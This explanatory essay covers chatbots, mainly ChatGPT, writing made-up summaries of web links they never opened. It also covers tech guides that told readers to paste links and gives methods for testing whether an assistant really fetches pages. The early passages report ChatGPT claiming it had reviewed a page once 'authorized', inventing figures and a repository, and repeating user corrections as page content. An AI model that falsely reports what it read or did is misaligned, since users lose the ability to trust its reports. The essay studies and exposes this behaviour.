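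In a longer conversation from the same week, a programmer took such a reason seriously. He asked ChatGPT for an English summary of a Chinese-language page on his own website about building a file system in Java. The address contained only the site's name and a page number, but he described the subject in his request and gave ChatGPT permission to visit the page.

ChatGPT gave the real reason for its first refusal, that it had no internet access, but also claimed that it could not read Chinese. When the programmer gave permission again, ChatGPT replied that it could not open websites "unless authorized by the website owner." On the third attempt, it said that it could understand Chinese after all but still needed authorization. The programmer granted it again, and ChatGPT thanked him, claimed to have reviewed the page, and gave a summary.

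The summary described a step-by-step guide that used a Java library called JNR-FUSE, which fit the programmer's description of the page. When he asked whether the page mentioned memory use, ChatGPT said it did not. He then mentioned seeing "2.2GB" and "5.5GB," and ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have found the figures on the page, and said they were the sizes of two test file systems. When he asked for the original wording, it wrote a Chinese paragraph containing both numbers, although it had earlier said it could not read Chinese.

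The same thing happened with the programmer's code. ChatGPT first invented a repository, an online folder of code, and withdrew it when challenged. When the programmer named the real one, ChatGPT described it as a collection of Java utilities and later as a file system. It also said the latest release was version 1.0.0, then changed its answer to 1.2.0 when the programmer said 1.0.0 was out of date.

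Much of what made these answers convincing came from the user's questions, since each correction gave ChatGPT another fact to repeat as though it had come from the page. The user first became suspicious because ChatGPT associated his site with fashion, beauty and food. That idea may have come from the word "blond" in the site's name.

The user's permission could not give ChatGPT web access, but it may have affected the wording of the replies. Once ChatGPT had written that it needed authorization and the user had given it, a summary was a natural continuation. Permission had this effect only some of the time. When the programmer later gave ChatGPT permission to visit the clock website, it refused several times before making up a time.

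### Bing and the same link

Willison also gave the 2021 Taylor Swift link to Bing's chatbot, which could use stored copies of pages. Bing displayed a search for the address and then one for "Taylor Swift argues for science education," the words in the slug. It reported that the article was not available and offered information from other sources about what Swift had done for science education.

Bing cited Swift's honorary doctorate from New York University and the references to nature on her album "Folklore," neither of which has much to do with teaching science. But the user could see that the article was missing, what Bing had searched for instead and which sources it had used. Both chatbots relied on the words in the slug, but ChatGPT made up the contents of an article from them, while Bing openly used them as a search query.

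Bing's software had looked for the page and failed to find it, so the model could receive that result along with the user's request. ChatGPT would have lacked that information even if it had answered more cautiously. Search doesn't prevent every invention, though. Willison had caught both Bing and Bard adding made-up material to text that should have come entirely from their search results. His Bing test, like the others, consisted of a single reply.

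Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison described as one of the main Microsoft executives in charge of Bing, equated hallucination with creativity in a February 2023 comment that Willison keeps among his posts tagged "hallucinations". A chatbot that suppressed hallucination would be "super-boring," Parakhin wrote, and would either answer "I don't know" all the time or only repeat its search results, which are sometimes wrong. He thought the chatbot should instead sound less confident when it was guessing.

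This is a reasonable position for many questions, but a less confident tone would not have fixed the Swift summary, because its reader would still have thought that an article existed. When an assistant can't open a link, the correct answer is "I don't know."

### Lying, hallucinating or generating

Willison had written on Mastodon that ChatGPT would "hallucinate" the contents of a link. Daniël Franke objected that the word implied more intelligence than the software had, and proposed "generate" instead.

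A month later, Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, defended the stronger word "lie". He agreed with the usual objection that language models have no intentions or opinions. But he thought new users urgently needed to know that ChatGPT makes things up, and that they would understand this faster from "ChatGPT will lie to you" than from a discussion of terminology. His favorite example was still the invented contents of a link, which he saw fooling people every day.

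Researchers have since given "lying" a narrower meaning. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word for cases in which a model knows the right answer but has an incentive to give a wrong one. The incentive can be an explicit instruction to mislead or a role such as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. For simple factual questions, the paper defines

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

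The first is the chance of a wrong answer under ordinary conditions, and the second is the chance of one when the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive. Willison's request for a summary gave ChatGPT no such reason, and there was no true account of the missing page for it to hide. By this standard, the Taylor Swift summary was a hallucination rather than a lie.

Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) objects that "hallucination" implies perception, which a language model doesn't have. Emsley (2023) makes the same objection in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal, after trying to use the chatbot for research. Emsley could not trace three of the five references it supplied. Emsley prefers "fabrication" (making up data or results) and "falsification" (manipulating, changing or omitting them), two terms from the US government's definition of research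 misconduct. Emsley thinks "confabulation" would be better if one assumes no malicious intent. In psychiatry, this means filling a gap in memory with something false that the person believes.

In the *hallucinations* feed of his blog, Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information, arguing in 2025 that "hallucination" once meant something made up out of nothing, but that people now use it for any error or imperfect summary. Under the broader meaning, the word no longer distinguishes a summary of a page ChatGPT never received from a careless summary of a page it did receive.

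Others prefer "bullshit" in the sense popularized by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that chatbots fit this description because they cannot care. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshitting," "hallucination" and "confabulation," arguing that all three terms are borrowed from human mental life and don't help us understand a chatbot's factual mistakes.

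For links, "fabrication" is useful because it can describe the summary without attributing a state of mind to the model. Franke's "generate" is accurate, but it also covers the summaries ChatGPT writes when a user pastes in the full text of an article. Willison's warning is easier to remember than these distinctions, but someone who has just pasted a link also needs to know that pasting the text would have worked.

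## A real news link with one word added, spring 2023

In late March 2023, a few weeks after Willison tried his invented links, another developer saw the same behavior with real ones. Pixeljets' *GPT "summarize this url" prompt is broken, and I fixed it* (2023), a post on the developer's blog, reports that typing "please summarize" followed by a link had been producing good summaries. This worked even for articles only a few hours old, although ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021. Then, in the same chat, the developer tried a link that led nowhere, and ChatGPT rejected it.

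The two replies together looked like good evidence that ChatGPT was fetching pages. An article from that morning couldn't have been in its training data, and a program that only guesses has no obvious way to distinguish real pages from nonexistent ones. The developer concluded that ChatGPT must have a web scraper, a program that downloads pages and extracts their text.

That belief lasted until the developer carefully checked the facts in a summary. To be certain, the developer started a new conversation and pasted in a real address with "-sky" added, so that it pointed to a page that did not exist. ChatGPT wrote a confident summary of it anyway.

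One reply is enough to show that ChatGPT could do this. Because ChatGPT evidently didn't need a page to write a good summary, the reply also removes the main reason to think the earlier summaries were genuine, though it doesn't prove they were fabricated. The post warned that OpenAI's new plugins might soon make its finding outdated.

Willison had suggested the same method to readers who still believed ChatGPT could open links. A tester who starts from a real link can compare ChatGPT's summary for the working address with its summary for the broken version. If the two have similar content, the real page probably contributed little or nothing to either.

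### What the earlier messages changed

The broken link in the developer's first check arrived in a chat that already contained a working one, so the earlier messages could have influenced the reply. As OpenAI explains in its documentation for developers, a language model handles each request independently, so the software has to send the earlier messages again along with the new one. Call the request with the working link x₁, ChatGPT's summary y₁, and the request with the broken link x₂. The probability of the next reply, y₂, was then

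P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)

In a new conversation it would have been P(y₂ | x₂).

The developer thought ChatGPT had used the earlier messages to work out that the broken link looked bad. This is plausible, because the model could compare the link with the working one before it, and a user who sends an odd-looking link right after getting a summary may well be testing the chatbot. In a new conversation, the model has no earlier link for comparison, and "-sky" looks like any other word in the slug.

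But the post doesn't establish that the chat history caused the refusal. As with Willison's links, chance might also explain a refusal in one chat and a summary in another. To find out, someone would have to paste the same broken link into both kinds of chat many times.

Later research confirms that earlier messages affect replies, though not always in the direction that would support the developer's explanation. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models series of related questions and recorded whether a behavior in one answer carried over to the next. On one set of harmful requests, three models refused with an average probability of 0.90 after refusing the previous request and 0.33 after answering it. Wrong answers carried over less. On one set of trivia questions, the probability of a wrong answer was 0.44 after another wrong answer and 0.32 after a right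 one.

The researchers had put similar questions next to each other, so some of this persistence may come from the questions rather than the history. Carryover weakened when they shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation. Either way, persistence would have made ChatGPT more likely to summarize the broken link after summarizing a working one. The developer got a refusal, so something else must have caused it, such as the contrast between the links or chance.

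Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of a model's own replies from the effect of the user's messages. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged," and had the model answer the final message again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one change improved the final result, although most changes made no difference.

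So a tester can't assume that earlier replies are harmless or predict which ones will matter. This is also a reason not to rely on asking "Did you really read the page?" in the same chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers, and a fabricated summary is a wrong answer.

### A test from someone selling a summarizer

The Pixeljets post also advertises a product. The author was building a newsletter service that summarized hundreds of articles an hour, and had made a tool that fetches a page, extracts the article and sends the text to OpenAI's model. Other programmers could use the tool through an online marketplace. The tool would be much less attractive if ChatGPT could already read links, so the author had a commercial reason to publicize the problem.

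Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test Willison's claim by adding a word to a link, checking that it no longer worked and asking for a summary. Willison had already gotten the same kind of result with invented links. His post also recommends Bing's chatbot as a good way to summarize pages for personal use, which suggests he wasn't trying to scare readers into buying a tool. In April, he publicly criticized a ZDNET guide that told people to paste links into ChatGPT.

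The commercial interest would matter more if the post had included an estimate of how often ChatGPT fabricated summaries. An author can choose which screenshots to publish, and a few striking ones wouldn't support such an estimate.

### Six kinds of link

The developer used a new article and an altered link. Testing an assistant properly requires a wider range of links, because the same reply can mean different things for different links.

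| Link | Reply has accurate details that the address doesn't reveal | Reply has only what the address suggests | Reply is a refusal or says the page is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real page from before the cutoff | Fetching or recall | Probably inference from the address | Fetching failed or never happened |
| Real page from after the cutoff | Fetching, or a search that found the same news | Probably inference from the address | Fetching failed or never happened |
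| Altered link | Recall of the original page, or a search that found it | Inference from the address | A failed fetch, or a link that looked implausible |
| Invented link | Impossible, because there is no page | Inference from the address | A failed fetch, or a link that looked implausible |
| Address with no descriptive words | Fetching, or recall if the page is old | Inference from the site name at most | Fetching failed or never happened |
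| New page whose text contradicts its slug | Fetching | Inference from the address | Fetching failed or never happened |

Refusals are the hardest replies to interpret. To show that an assistant checks whether pages exist, a tester needs pairs of equally plausible-looking links, one working and one broken. If the assistant accurately summarizes the working pages and reports that the others are missing, it is probably checking.

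The tester should also open every altered link first, as Willison advised. Some sites find an article using only the number in its address, so a link with an extra word may still lead to the original page.

The page that contradicts its slug is the most useful of the six, because reading the page and guessing from its URL lead to opposite answers. The tester will usually have to write and publish it. It should be readable without a login or payment, and its text shouldn't depend on scripts that run in the browser, which Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists as unsupported. Otherwise, even an assistant that can fetch pages might fail on this one.

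Owning the site also gives the tester access to the server's log of visits. OpenAI states that when a user's question leads ChatGPT to visit a page, the visit may appear under the name ChatGPT-User. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists similar names for other assistants, including Claude-User and Perplexity-User. Other programs can copy these names, but OpenAI publishes the network addresses its visits come from, so the tester can check a visit's address against those.

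The assistant may have received the text even if the log is empty. Google's *URL context* describes a link-reading tool for developers that first looks for a stored copy and requests the live page only if there is none. Anthropic's tool also reuses stored results. Using a newly published page reduces this problem because there has been little time for anyone to store it.

Developers can get a more direct record. Google's tool lists each address and whether the retrieval worked. Anthropic's returns the page's text and the time of retrieval, or an error code such as "url_not_accessible." Even when Anthropic's tool can't open the page, the overall request counts as successful, so a tester has to look for the error inside the response.

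A successful fetch proves only that the assistant could open that page. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes how ChatGPT, though able to browse, invented a summary of an article on a site that blocked it.

### A new conversation for every prompt

Testing thirty links in one chat may affect the results, because a chatbot's earlier answers can influence its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured this effect on simple judgments. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready to use, either on their own or after a series of answers that were mostly yes or mostly no. The earlier answers moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty.

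The shift was about twice as large for questions that a model answered inconsistently even without any conversation history. Requests to summarize links may be among these, since ChatGPT sometimes refused them and sometimes didn't. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item. The study didn't test links, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them, but starting a new chat takes almost no effort.

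The Pixeljets developer could keep earlier conversations out by starting a new chat, but ChatGPT can now carry information between conversations. OpenAI says the "Reference chat history" setting lets ChatGPT use relevant information from past chats. Even a temporary chat may draw on saved memories and the user's standing instructions. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the user can prevent this by choosing "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message.

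The wording of the request should also stay the same. "Summarize this page" and "Can you open this page?" invite different replies, and a question that mentions something on the page gives the assistant material to repeat.

A tester also needs several attempts at each link, because one reply may not be typical. If an assistant fabricates a summary with probability p each time, the chance of catching it at least once in n separate conversations is

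1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant fabricates one time in five, a single attempt has a 20% chance of catching it, and ten attempts have an 89% chance. Ten refusals in a row still wouldn't prove that an assistant never fabricates, because one that fabricates one time in four would produce that result about 6% of the time.

Temkit repeated each condition ten times. *B-score* (2025), a study of bias in repeated answers, asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one continuous chat. A link test could use the same design to measure directly how much the conversation history affects the answers.

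### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a tester publishes a short, made-up news story at this address:

`example.org/news/city-library-extends-opening-hours`

The text says the opposite. The library is cutting its opening hours to 41 a week, it has painted its front door green, and its new director is named Okafor. The tester drew these details at random, with 40 possible numbers of hours, 10 colors and 100 surnames. An assistant without the text can't do better than chance on details picked this way, so its probability of getting all three right is at most

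1/40 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/40,000

Suppose an assistant that received the page would include all three in half of its summaries. It is then at least 0.5 ÷ (1/40,000) = 20,000 times as likely to write a summary with all three as an assistant that didn't receive the page. A summary that says only that the library will open for longer is strong evidence that the assistant didn't receive the page.

The tester asks for a summary in ten new conversations, then in ten more with "-sky" added to the link. In this imaginary run, all ten summaries of the real page describe longer hours and pleased readers. Nine of the ten replies to the altered link do too, and one says the page doesn't exist. The server logged no visits from the assistant.

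The assistant bases its summaries on the words in the web address. Its one correct report of a missing page was luck. A tester who tried each link only once would have had a one-in-ten chance of getting that reply. The tester would then have had a summary for the working link and a rejection for the broken one, like the Pixeljets developer.

The result could also have been mixed. If four of the ten summaries of the real page had included the 41 hours, the green door and Okafor, while six described longer hours, the assistant would almost certainly have received the page's text in those four conversations. The other six summaries would most likely be guesses from the address, and a user who got one could not tell it from a real summary without opening the page.

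## A journalist checks ChatGPT's summaries of his own articles

Writers can spot mistakes in a summary of their own article without rereading it. In Fast Company's *This ChatGPT feature has huge potential*, a column apparently from early 2023, a journalist gave ChatGPT links to his five most recent articles. All five summaries included things he hadn't written. He caught the mistakes and decided he couldn't use the feature, but he mostly blamed them on poor reading and never raised the possibility that ChatGPT hadn't received the articles.

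The journalist got the idea from ChatGPT, which included summarizing in its answer when he asked what it could do. He hoped that summaries would help him decide which articles to read in full. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was praising the same ability at about that time, calling it "absolutely huge for me" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman loves that ChatGPT means he doesn't have to*).

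ChatGPT could summarize text that a user pasted in, but the columnist pasted links. He told his readers to type "summarize this" and add a URL, and he wrote that ChatGPT could even handle links to PDFs.

### Who wrote the column, and when

Fast Company's Middle East edition carries the column without a byline or a date, but the writer was probably Doug Aamoth. One of the five articles in the test recommends four sites for free Zoom backgrounds. It looks like an expanded version of Aamoth's *Find the Best Free Zoom Backgrounds*, which recommended three such sites to Fast Company's readers in April 2022.

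The column's date matters because ChatGPT gained browsing during 2023. Another of the five articles, Fast Company's *3 free ChatGPT Chrome extensions to make you more productive*, calls Google's chatbot "impending," so it must predate Bard's opening on March 21. That article was still among the writer's five latest, so the column probably followed within a few weeks.

Browsing was still new to paying subscribers in mid-May, when *Next-Level ChatGPT* (Catacora, 2023) described it as an optional beta feature, so the columnist was almost certainly using ChatGPT without it. Even if he wrote later than the evidence suggests, he would have had to turn browsing on, and he doesn't mention doing so.

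### Five links, five summaries

| Article | What the summary got right | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3 free ChatGPT Chrome extensions to make you more productive* | Almost nothing | A count of five extensions, and two extensions that aren't in the article | All three real extensions |
| *Phishing scams are getting more devious. Here's how to outwit them* | Two of three pieces of advice | An attack using malware sent by email | The actual scam, a phony antivirus invoice with the phone number of a fake help line |
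| *YouTube TV is great—and these 4 hidden features make it even better* | A few tips at most | More tips than the article contains | "A bunch of stuff" |
| *These 4 sites offer the best free Zoom video backgrounds* | Most of the first three sentences | Advice to choose suitable backgrounds for professional calls | Not reported |
| *The iPhone's white noise machine and other fun, little-known features* | Two features | Four tips | Three features |

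The columnist gave exact counts for the iPhone article but rough descriptions for most of the others, so nobody can calculate an overall error rate from his test. The test also covered only one writer at one magazine, and most of the articles were lists of tips or products. All five summaries contained an invention, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if only 55% of such summaries contained one.

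ChatGPT can't have recalled the article about extensions, because ChatGPT's training data ended 14 months before its release. It probably didn't recall the other four either, since they were recent. Aamoth's earlier Zoom article shows that a recent piece can rework an older one, but even the earlier version appeared after the training data ended.

The address of the 2022 Zoom article consists of the site name, an article number and the words "best free zoom backgrounds." It doesn't include the date or the number of sites. If the five addresses in the test followed this pattern, ChatGPT could have learned the subject of each article from them, but not how many items it contained. That would explain why ChatGPT gave the number of extensions as five when the number in the page's headline is three, and why it listed too many YouTube TV features.

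The missing date may also explain why the columnist reports no refusals for these links. ChatGPT had treated the March 2023 date in Willison's link as being in the future, but an undated address doesn't show that the page is newer than the training data.

The summaries also seem to have been better on subjects that ChatGPT's training data covered well. People had been publishing iPhone tips and collections of Zoom backgrounds for years before the cutoff, and the columnist thought those two summaries started well. No one had written about Chrome extensions for ChatGPT by September 2021, and that summary was almost entirely wrong. An assistant that had read the pages would have been less likely to do so much worse on a new subject. One exception is the YouTube TV summary, which was also poor even though the service had been around since 2017.

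### Scoring the iPhone summary

The iPhone article is the only one with enough detail for a proper score. ChatGPT listed six features, of which two were in the article and four were not. It missed three others, so the article must have had five. This gives two measures:

precision = correct items ÷ items in the summary = 2/6 ≈ 33%

coverage = correct items ÷ items in the article = 2/5 = 40%

Precision and coverage are both necessary, because an assistant can score well on one while doing badly on the other. A summary that named a single correct feature would have 100% precision but only 20% coverage. A summary that listed every feature of the iPhone would have 100% coverage but such low precision that it would be useless. The summary of the extensions article scores zero on both.

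Even the score for the iPhone article may be too high. The headline names one of the five features, the white noise machine. The columnist doesn't say which two ChatGPT got right, but if the web address also contained "white noise" and ChatGPT repeated it, then ChatGPT got only one of the other five items in its summary right, and found only one of the other four features in the article.

A guess could easily match one or two features, because lists of this kind draw on a common stock of tips. Fortune (2016), for example, told readers to ask Siri which planes were overhead and to use the phone as a level. Suppose 30 such tips are in circulation, the article covers five of them, and ChatGPT picks six at random. It will match 6 × 5/30 = 1 tip on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. The 30 is an assumption, but two matches are weak evidence that ChatGPT had the article.

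The score measures how well the summary represents the article, not whether its tips work. The columnist objected to the four extra tips because he hadn't written them, but some may have been good advice for an iPhone owner. Someone who tried the tips and found that they worked would probably trust the summary more, which makes its misrepresentation of the article harder to notice.

### Why the summaries sounded right

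The columnist was excited when he first saw a summary. It looked believable, and he began to calculate how much time he would save. He didn't wonder whether it was accurate until he read it properly.

The Zoom summary helps to explain this. A summary usually opens by stating the article's subject, which a descriptive web address reveals. ChatGPT could write that an article recommends places to find free Zoom backgrounds without knowing any of the places. After several correct opening sentences, a reader has little reason to suspect that the details don't come from the article.

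The details also distinguish two articles on the same subject. Aamoth's 2022 list starts with Pexels, a site with almost 140,000 background images, and goes on to Unsplash and Canva. Primer Magazine's *7 Places to Get Better Free Zoom Backgrounds*, from 2020, starts with pictures and videos that Twitter users had made. The words "best free zoom backgrounds" would suit either article, so ChatGPT can't work out from them which sites to name.

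ChatGPT's advice about professional calls looks like advice that articles on this subject often give. Primer Magazine promised its readers "meeting-worthy" backgrounds, and many similar articles may well recommend something suitable for work. The columnist gave no such advice, so ChatGPT was probably guessing.

The phishing summary has the same problem, with worse consequences. Much security advice applies to many kinds of scam, so ChatGPT could get two recommendations right while describing the wrong attack. Someone who relied on the summary would learn to worry about malware in an email, but would learn nothing about the scam in the article, which got the victim to call a phone number.

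All this made ChatGPT especially bad for the columnist's purpose, which was to get summaries of articles he hadn't read. He could not have noticed that the tips were wrong, and the part he could trust, the subject, was already in the headline.

### What the columnist blamed

He attributed the failures to "content freshness, AI tuning, and basic reading." He thought it might be unrealistic to expect ChatGPT to take in a recent article, because it often declined to discuss recent news on the grounds that its data was two years old. But an article's age hardly matters once its text is in the prompt. ChatGPT could summarize a complaint filed in 2023 when Riehl pasted in sections of it.

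Better tuning or reading comprehension might have reduced ChatGPT's mistakes with text it was given, but wouldn't have put the columnist's articles into the prompt.

He then asked for summaries of books, without giving any links, and ChatGPT did better. Its summary of David Morrell's novel *First Blood*, the source of the first Rambo film, had no errors until the last sentence, which had Rambo end up in a jail cell. In the novel, he dies. The film more or less implies that he is going to jail, so ChatGPT may have mixed up the two versions.

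The columnist reasonably attributed the difference to the hundreds of existing summaries of well-known books that ChatGPT had probably learned from. He concluded that when someone asked for a summary, ChatGPT assembled a plausible answer from what it had learned about the subject, in this case Rambo, instead of reading and analyzing the text. He thought this would also explain the article summaries, which ChatGPT would have put together from what it had learned about iPhone features or YouTube TV.

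This is very close to the right explanation, but he missed that ChatGPT had nothing to read. He had given it the title of a novel and five links, without the text of the novel or the articles. His column ends by saying that the next step is to teach ChatGPT how to read, which suggests waiting for a better model. His readers could have gotten much better summaries that same day by pasting in the text.

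### Catching the errors but not the cause

The columnist knew what a summary of his own article should contain, but not how ChatGPT had produced one. He compared each summary with his text and found a mixture of correct points, mistakes and omissions. Someone who had skimmed the article might write a similar summary. Since he already believed that ChatGPT accepted links, careless reading was a natural explanation.

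A summary full of errors doesn't prove that the assistant never received the text. Apple later had trouble with an iPhone feature that summarizes news alerts. The software had the alerts, but Tangermann, writing for the news site Futurism, described weeks of false summaries and quoted a complaint that one of them got every fact wrong.

Some errors are much better evidence than others. One wrong detail could come from either cause. The summary of the extensions article is harder to explain as bad reading, because the article is only a few hundred words long and names each extension in a heading: ChatGPT Writer, ChatGPT for Google and Engage AI. Suppose a careless assistant that has the text leaves out each name one time in five, independently. It will leave out all three in

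1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125

of its summaries, or less than 1%. An assistant that knows only the subject, and whose training data is older than the extensions, will leave out all three almost every time. Real omissions may not be independent, which would make the contrast smaller, but this one summary still says more about the cause than the four others.

The columnist used all this information to judge the summaries. Other journalists could do the same, as a ZDNET writer did when she compared ChatGPT's summary of her own article with what she had written. An author learns more by comparing two summaries of the same article, one made from the link and one from the pasted text. If ChatGPT had named all three extensions as soon as the columnist pasted in his article, he would have known that the link was the problem.

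## Guides and prompt templates that told people to paste links

Like the Fast Company columnist, several technology sites told readers to give ChatGPT a link, publishing step-by-step instructions during 2023. Most warned that the summary might contain mistakes, but very few warned that ChatGPT might not have received the article.

Information that ChatGPT could not open links was already public. Cemper had explained this to search marketers before March 10, 2023, when Willison called the idea that it could "a really common misconception."

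### How ZDNET's instructions changed

Jada Jones wrote ZDNET's *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book, article, or research paper*, which the site revised at least twice. The original wording is known mainly from two readers, one who recommended it and one who objected to it.

The recommendation came from RAAF Runway, a Royal Australian Air Force site that published a digest of the guide. The instructions were to open an article in a separate tab, log in to ChatGPT, type a prompt and paste the article's URL. According to the digest, this worked for any text, "no matter the date." The Air Force suggested using the summaries to decide whether a long document was worth reading in full, as the Fast Company columnist had hoped to do.

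The digest also gave the source a "high credibility" rating, taken from a website that rates news outlets. The rating covered the outlet as a whole, so readers couldn't use it to judge whether this particular instruction worked.

The Pixeljets developer objected publicly on April 5. He quoted the guide's prompt, "TLDR:" (short for "too long, didn't read") followed by a link, and replied that ChatGPT had no access to the internet. He suggested that readers try his "-sky" test.

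He also quoted a passage claiming that users could upload a PDF to ChatGPT. He knew of no way to do that at the time, and the mistake made him suspect that an AI had written part of the guide, though a person could easily have made it too. He tried to post a comment on the article but couldn't get through the site's sign-up process.

The text had changed by April 28, the date of a repost by Hi-Network (2023) under the same title. That repost is the only dated copy found, so the revision may be slightly older. Jones still told readers to type "TLDR:" and paste a link, but she now called the method "hit or miss." Sometimes ChatGPT gave a seemingly accurate summary, and sometimes it hallucinated or replied that it couldn't access the internet. She recommended reading the whole article first, and said pasting in the text was more reliable but more tedious. In a note, the editor mentioned "additional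 context" but did not admit that the earlier instruction was wrong. It is unclear whether the developer's complaint prompted the change.

ChatGPT without browsing opened none of the links, so an accurate summary was either recall or a good guess. "Hit or miss" is a fair description of the results, but it wrongly suggests that ChatGPT opened some links and failed to open others. Jones included a screenshot of a summary that she had compared with the article and found accurate. Readers could easily have taken it as proof that the method worked at least some of the time.

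Jones's example of a failed summary was one of her own article about Lemon8, a new app from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ChatGPT apparently described a TikTok trend instead. Her caption said that the trend might exist, but "that's not what the article is about." An unsigned, slightly reworded mirror of the guide, *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book article or research paper*, says she had written the Lemon8 article "this week," so it was about a year and a half newer than ChatGPT's training data, and ChatGPT could not have recalled it.

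The surviving text includes neither the link nor the full summary, so we don't know which words ChatGPT was given. If the address contained both "Lemon8" and "TikTok", a trend would have been a sensible guess.

Jones wrote in the body of the guide that ChatGPT had made up "a few details," but a summary that describes a trend when the article is about an app has the subject wrong. She blamed the article's date, warning that ChatGPT might hallucinate when given information from after 2021. Like the Fast Company columnist, she caught the errors by comparing the summary with her own article, but didn't conclude that ChatGPT had never received the article.

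A later version, still online in May 2024, reversed the instruction. "You cannot paste a URL into ChatGPT," ZDNET told readers, adding that anyone who tried would get a reply saying the chatbot couldn't access websites. For research, Jones suggested asking about the subject instead, for example how having a twin affects a person's marriage. This was a more honest way to use ChatGPT's general knowledge, because the user wouldn't mistake the answer for the findings of a particular paper.

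But the Lemon8 example was still there, so readers could learn from the same page that ChatGPT would refuse a link and that it had once accepted one and invented a summary. The statement that ChatGPT would refuse could even mislead readers further, because those who believed it would have more reason to trust any summary that did appear. By May 2024, this blanket statement was also wrong for paying users, who could browse the web with ChatGPT.

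ZDNET states on the page that its editors fact-check every article, and they may well have checked this one. An editor who followed the original steps with a link to a familiar story would probably have received a believable summary and concluded that the instructions worked.

### The same instruction on other sites

Tom's Guide published *How to use ChatGPT to summarize an article* when some readers were still waiting for access to Bing's chatbot. Anita George wrote *How to use ChatGPT to summarize a book or article* for Digital Trends when ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. Microsoft published *Using ChatGPT for summarizing and paraphrasing text* in April 2023 and updated it in August 2024. GeeksforGeeks published *How to Use ChatGPT to Summarize an Article* in September 2023. The automation company Zapier first published a guide in May 2023, but the wording below comes from Lau's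 July 2024 update, *How to use ChatGPT to summarize an article*.

| Guide | What readers should give ChatGPT | Warning | Did it warn that ChatGPT might not have the article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | "TLDR" and a link | ChatGPT's information ends in September 2021, and the article is worth reading later | No |
| Digital Trends | A request and a link | Summaries can contain mistakes, so read the article | No |
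| GeeksforGeeks | "TLDR" and a link, or the text if there is no link | ChatGPT has old data and can be inaccurate | No |
| Microsoft | "Summarize this" with a link or the full text | ChatGPT may use its general knowledge instead of the text | Almost |
| Lau | A link, or the full text for users of GPT-3.5 | Check the facts, and expect to lose some detail | Only indirectly |

Tom's Guide gave the most misleading assurance, telling readers that an AI summary "won't have altered the information at all," so any inaccuracy would come from the original article. It also recommended the same steps for ChatGPT and Bing, although Bing could use a stored copy of the page and ChatGPT had only the address. Someone who tried both might have gotten two believable summaries, only one of them based on the article.

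The Tom's Guide instruction was still online in April 2026. By then, all ChatGPT users had access to web search, so the advice had become much safer, though the explanation was still wrong.

Digital Trends' own guide included an example of ChatGPT inventing a book. When George asked about Prince Harry's memoir *Spare*, published in January 2023, ChatGPT replied that it didn't exist and recommended a different memoir by him, which it had made up. The invented title closely resembled that of a 2021 documentary series. George told readers to choose books from before September 2021, but set no such limit for articles. She wrote that summarizing a news article seemed "even easier," especially with a link. She seems to have assumed that the link would supply whatever ChatGPT's training data lacked.

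GeeksforGeeks likewise told readers to paste in the text if the content wasn't online or they didn't have the link. But pasting the text was the method that worked for every article short enough to fit in the prompt, including those anyone could read online.

The guide strongly resembles two others. Niche Pursuits' *How To Use ChatGPT To Summarize An Article* also describes "TLDR" as an expression popular with writers and suggests a different method for content that isn't on the internet. GeeksforGeeks opens with a "confession" about reading reviews before starting a new series, and Lau with one about reading episode recaps. Both call ChatGPT's summaries hit or miss. It isn't clear who borrowed from whom, or whether they shared a source, but advice can spread this way without each writer testing it.

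Microsoft warned that ChatGPT might draw on "its entire bank of knowledge rather than the text itself," and that summaries of older material might be more accurate because ChatGPT was more likely to have learned it. We would expect both if the chatbot had received only a link. But Microsoft described the problem as getting the AI to focus, as though it had the text and strayed from it. A reader who accepted that explanation would try a clearer prompt instead of pasting in the article, which would have solved the problem.

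Lau's instructions were mostly right for 2024. Lau told users still on GPT-3.5 to paste the full text, but explained why only near the end, where the guide says that only paying users can have ChatGPT summarize websites and that this doesn't work on pages that require a subscription. Lau also suggested clicking "Regenerate response" after an unsatisfactory summary. That might help if ChatGPT had the page, but otherwise it would only produce another made-up summary.

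For Zapier's demonstration, Lau chose Wikipedia's article on the last episode of *The Good Place*. The article's address contains the names of both the series and the episode. After a couple of vague attempts, Lau asked what happened to each main character and got the answer she wanted. ChatGPT could have read the page or recalled the ending of a popular show, much as it could recall the career of Bill Gates. *4 Ways to Let ChatGPT Read PDFs* demonstrates the link method with Article One of the US Constitution, which ChatGPT could also discuss without opening the link.

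### When checking for errors doesn't help

"Check for errors" is good advice when the assistant has the document, because the reader can expect most of the summary to reflect the document and look for the exceptions. OpenAI still gave this advice in May 2026, telling users to verify important claims in a summary against the original.

When an assistant has only the address of a page it never learned in training, the summary doesn't depend on what the page says.

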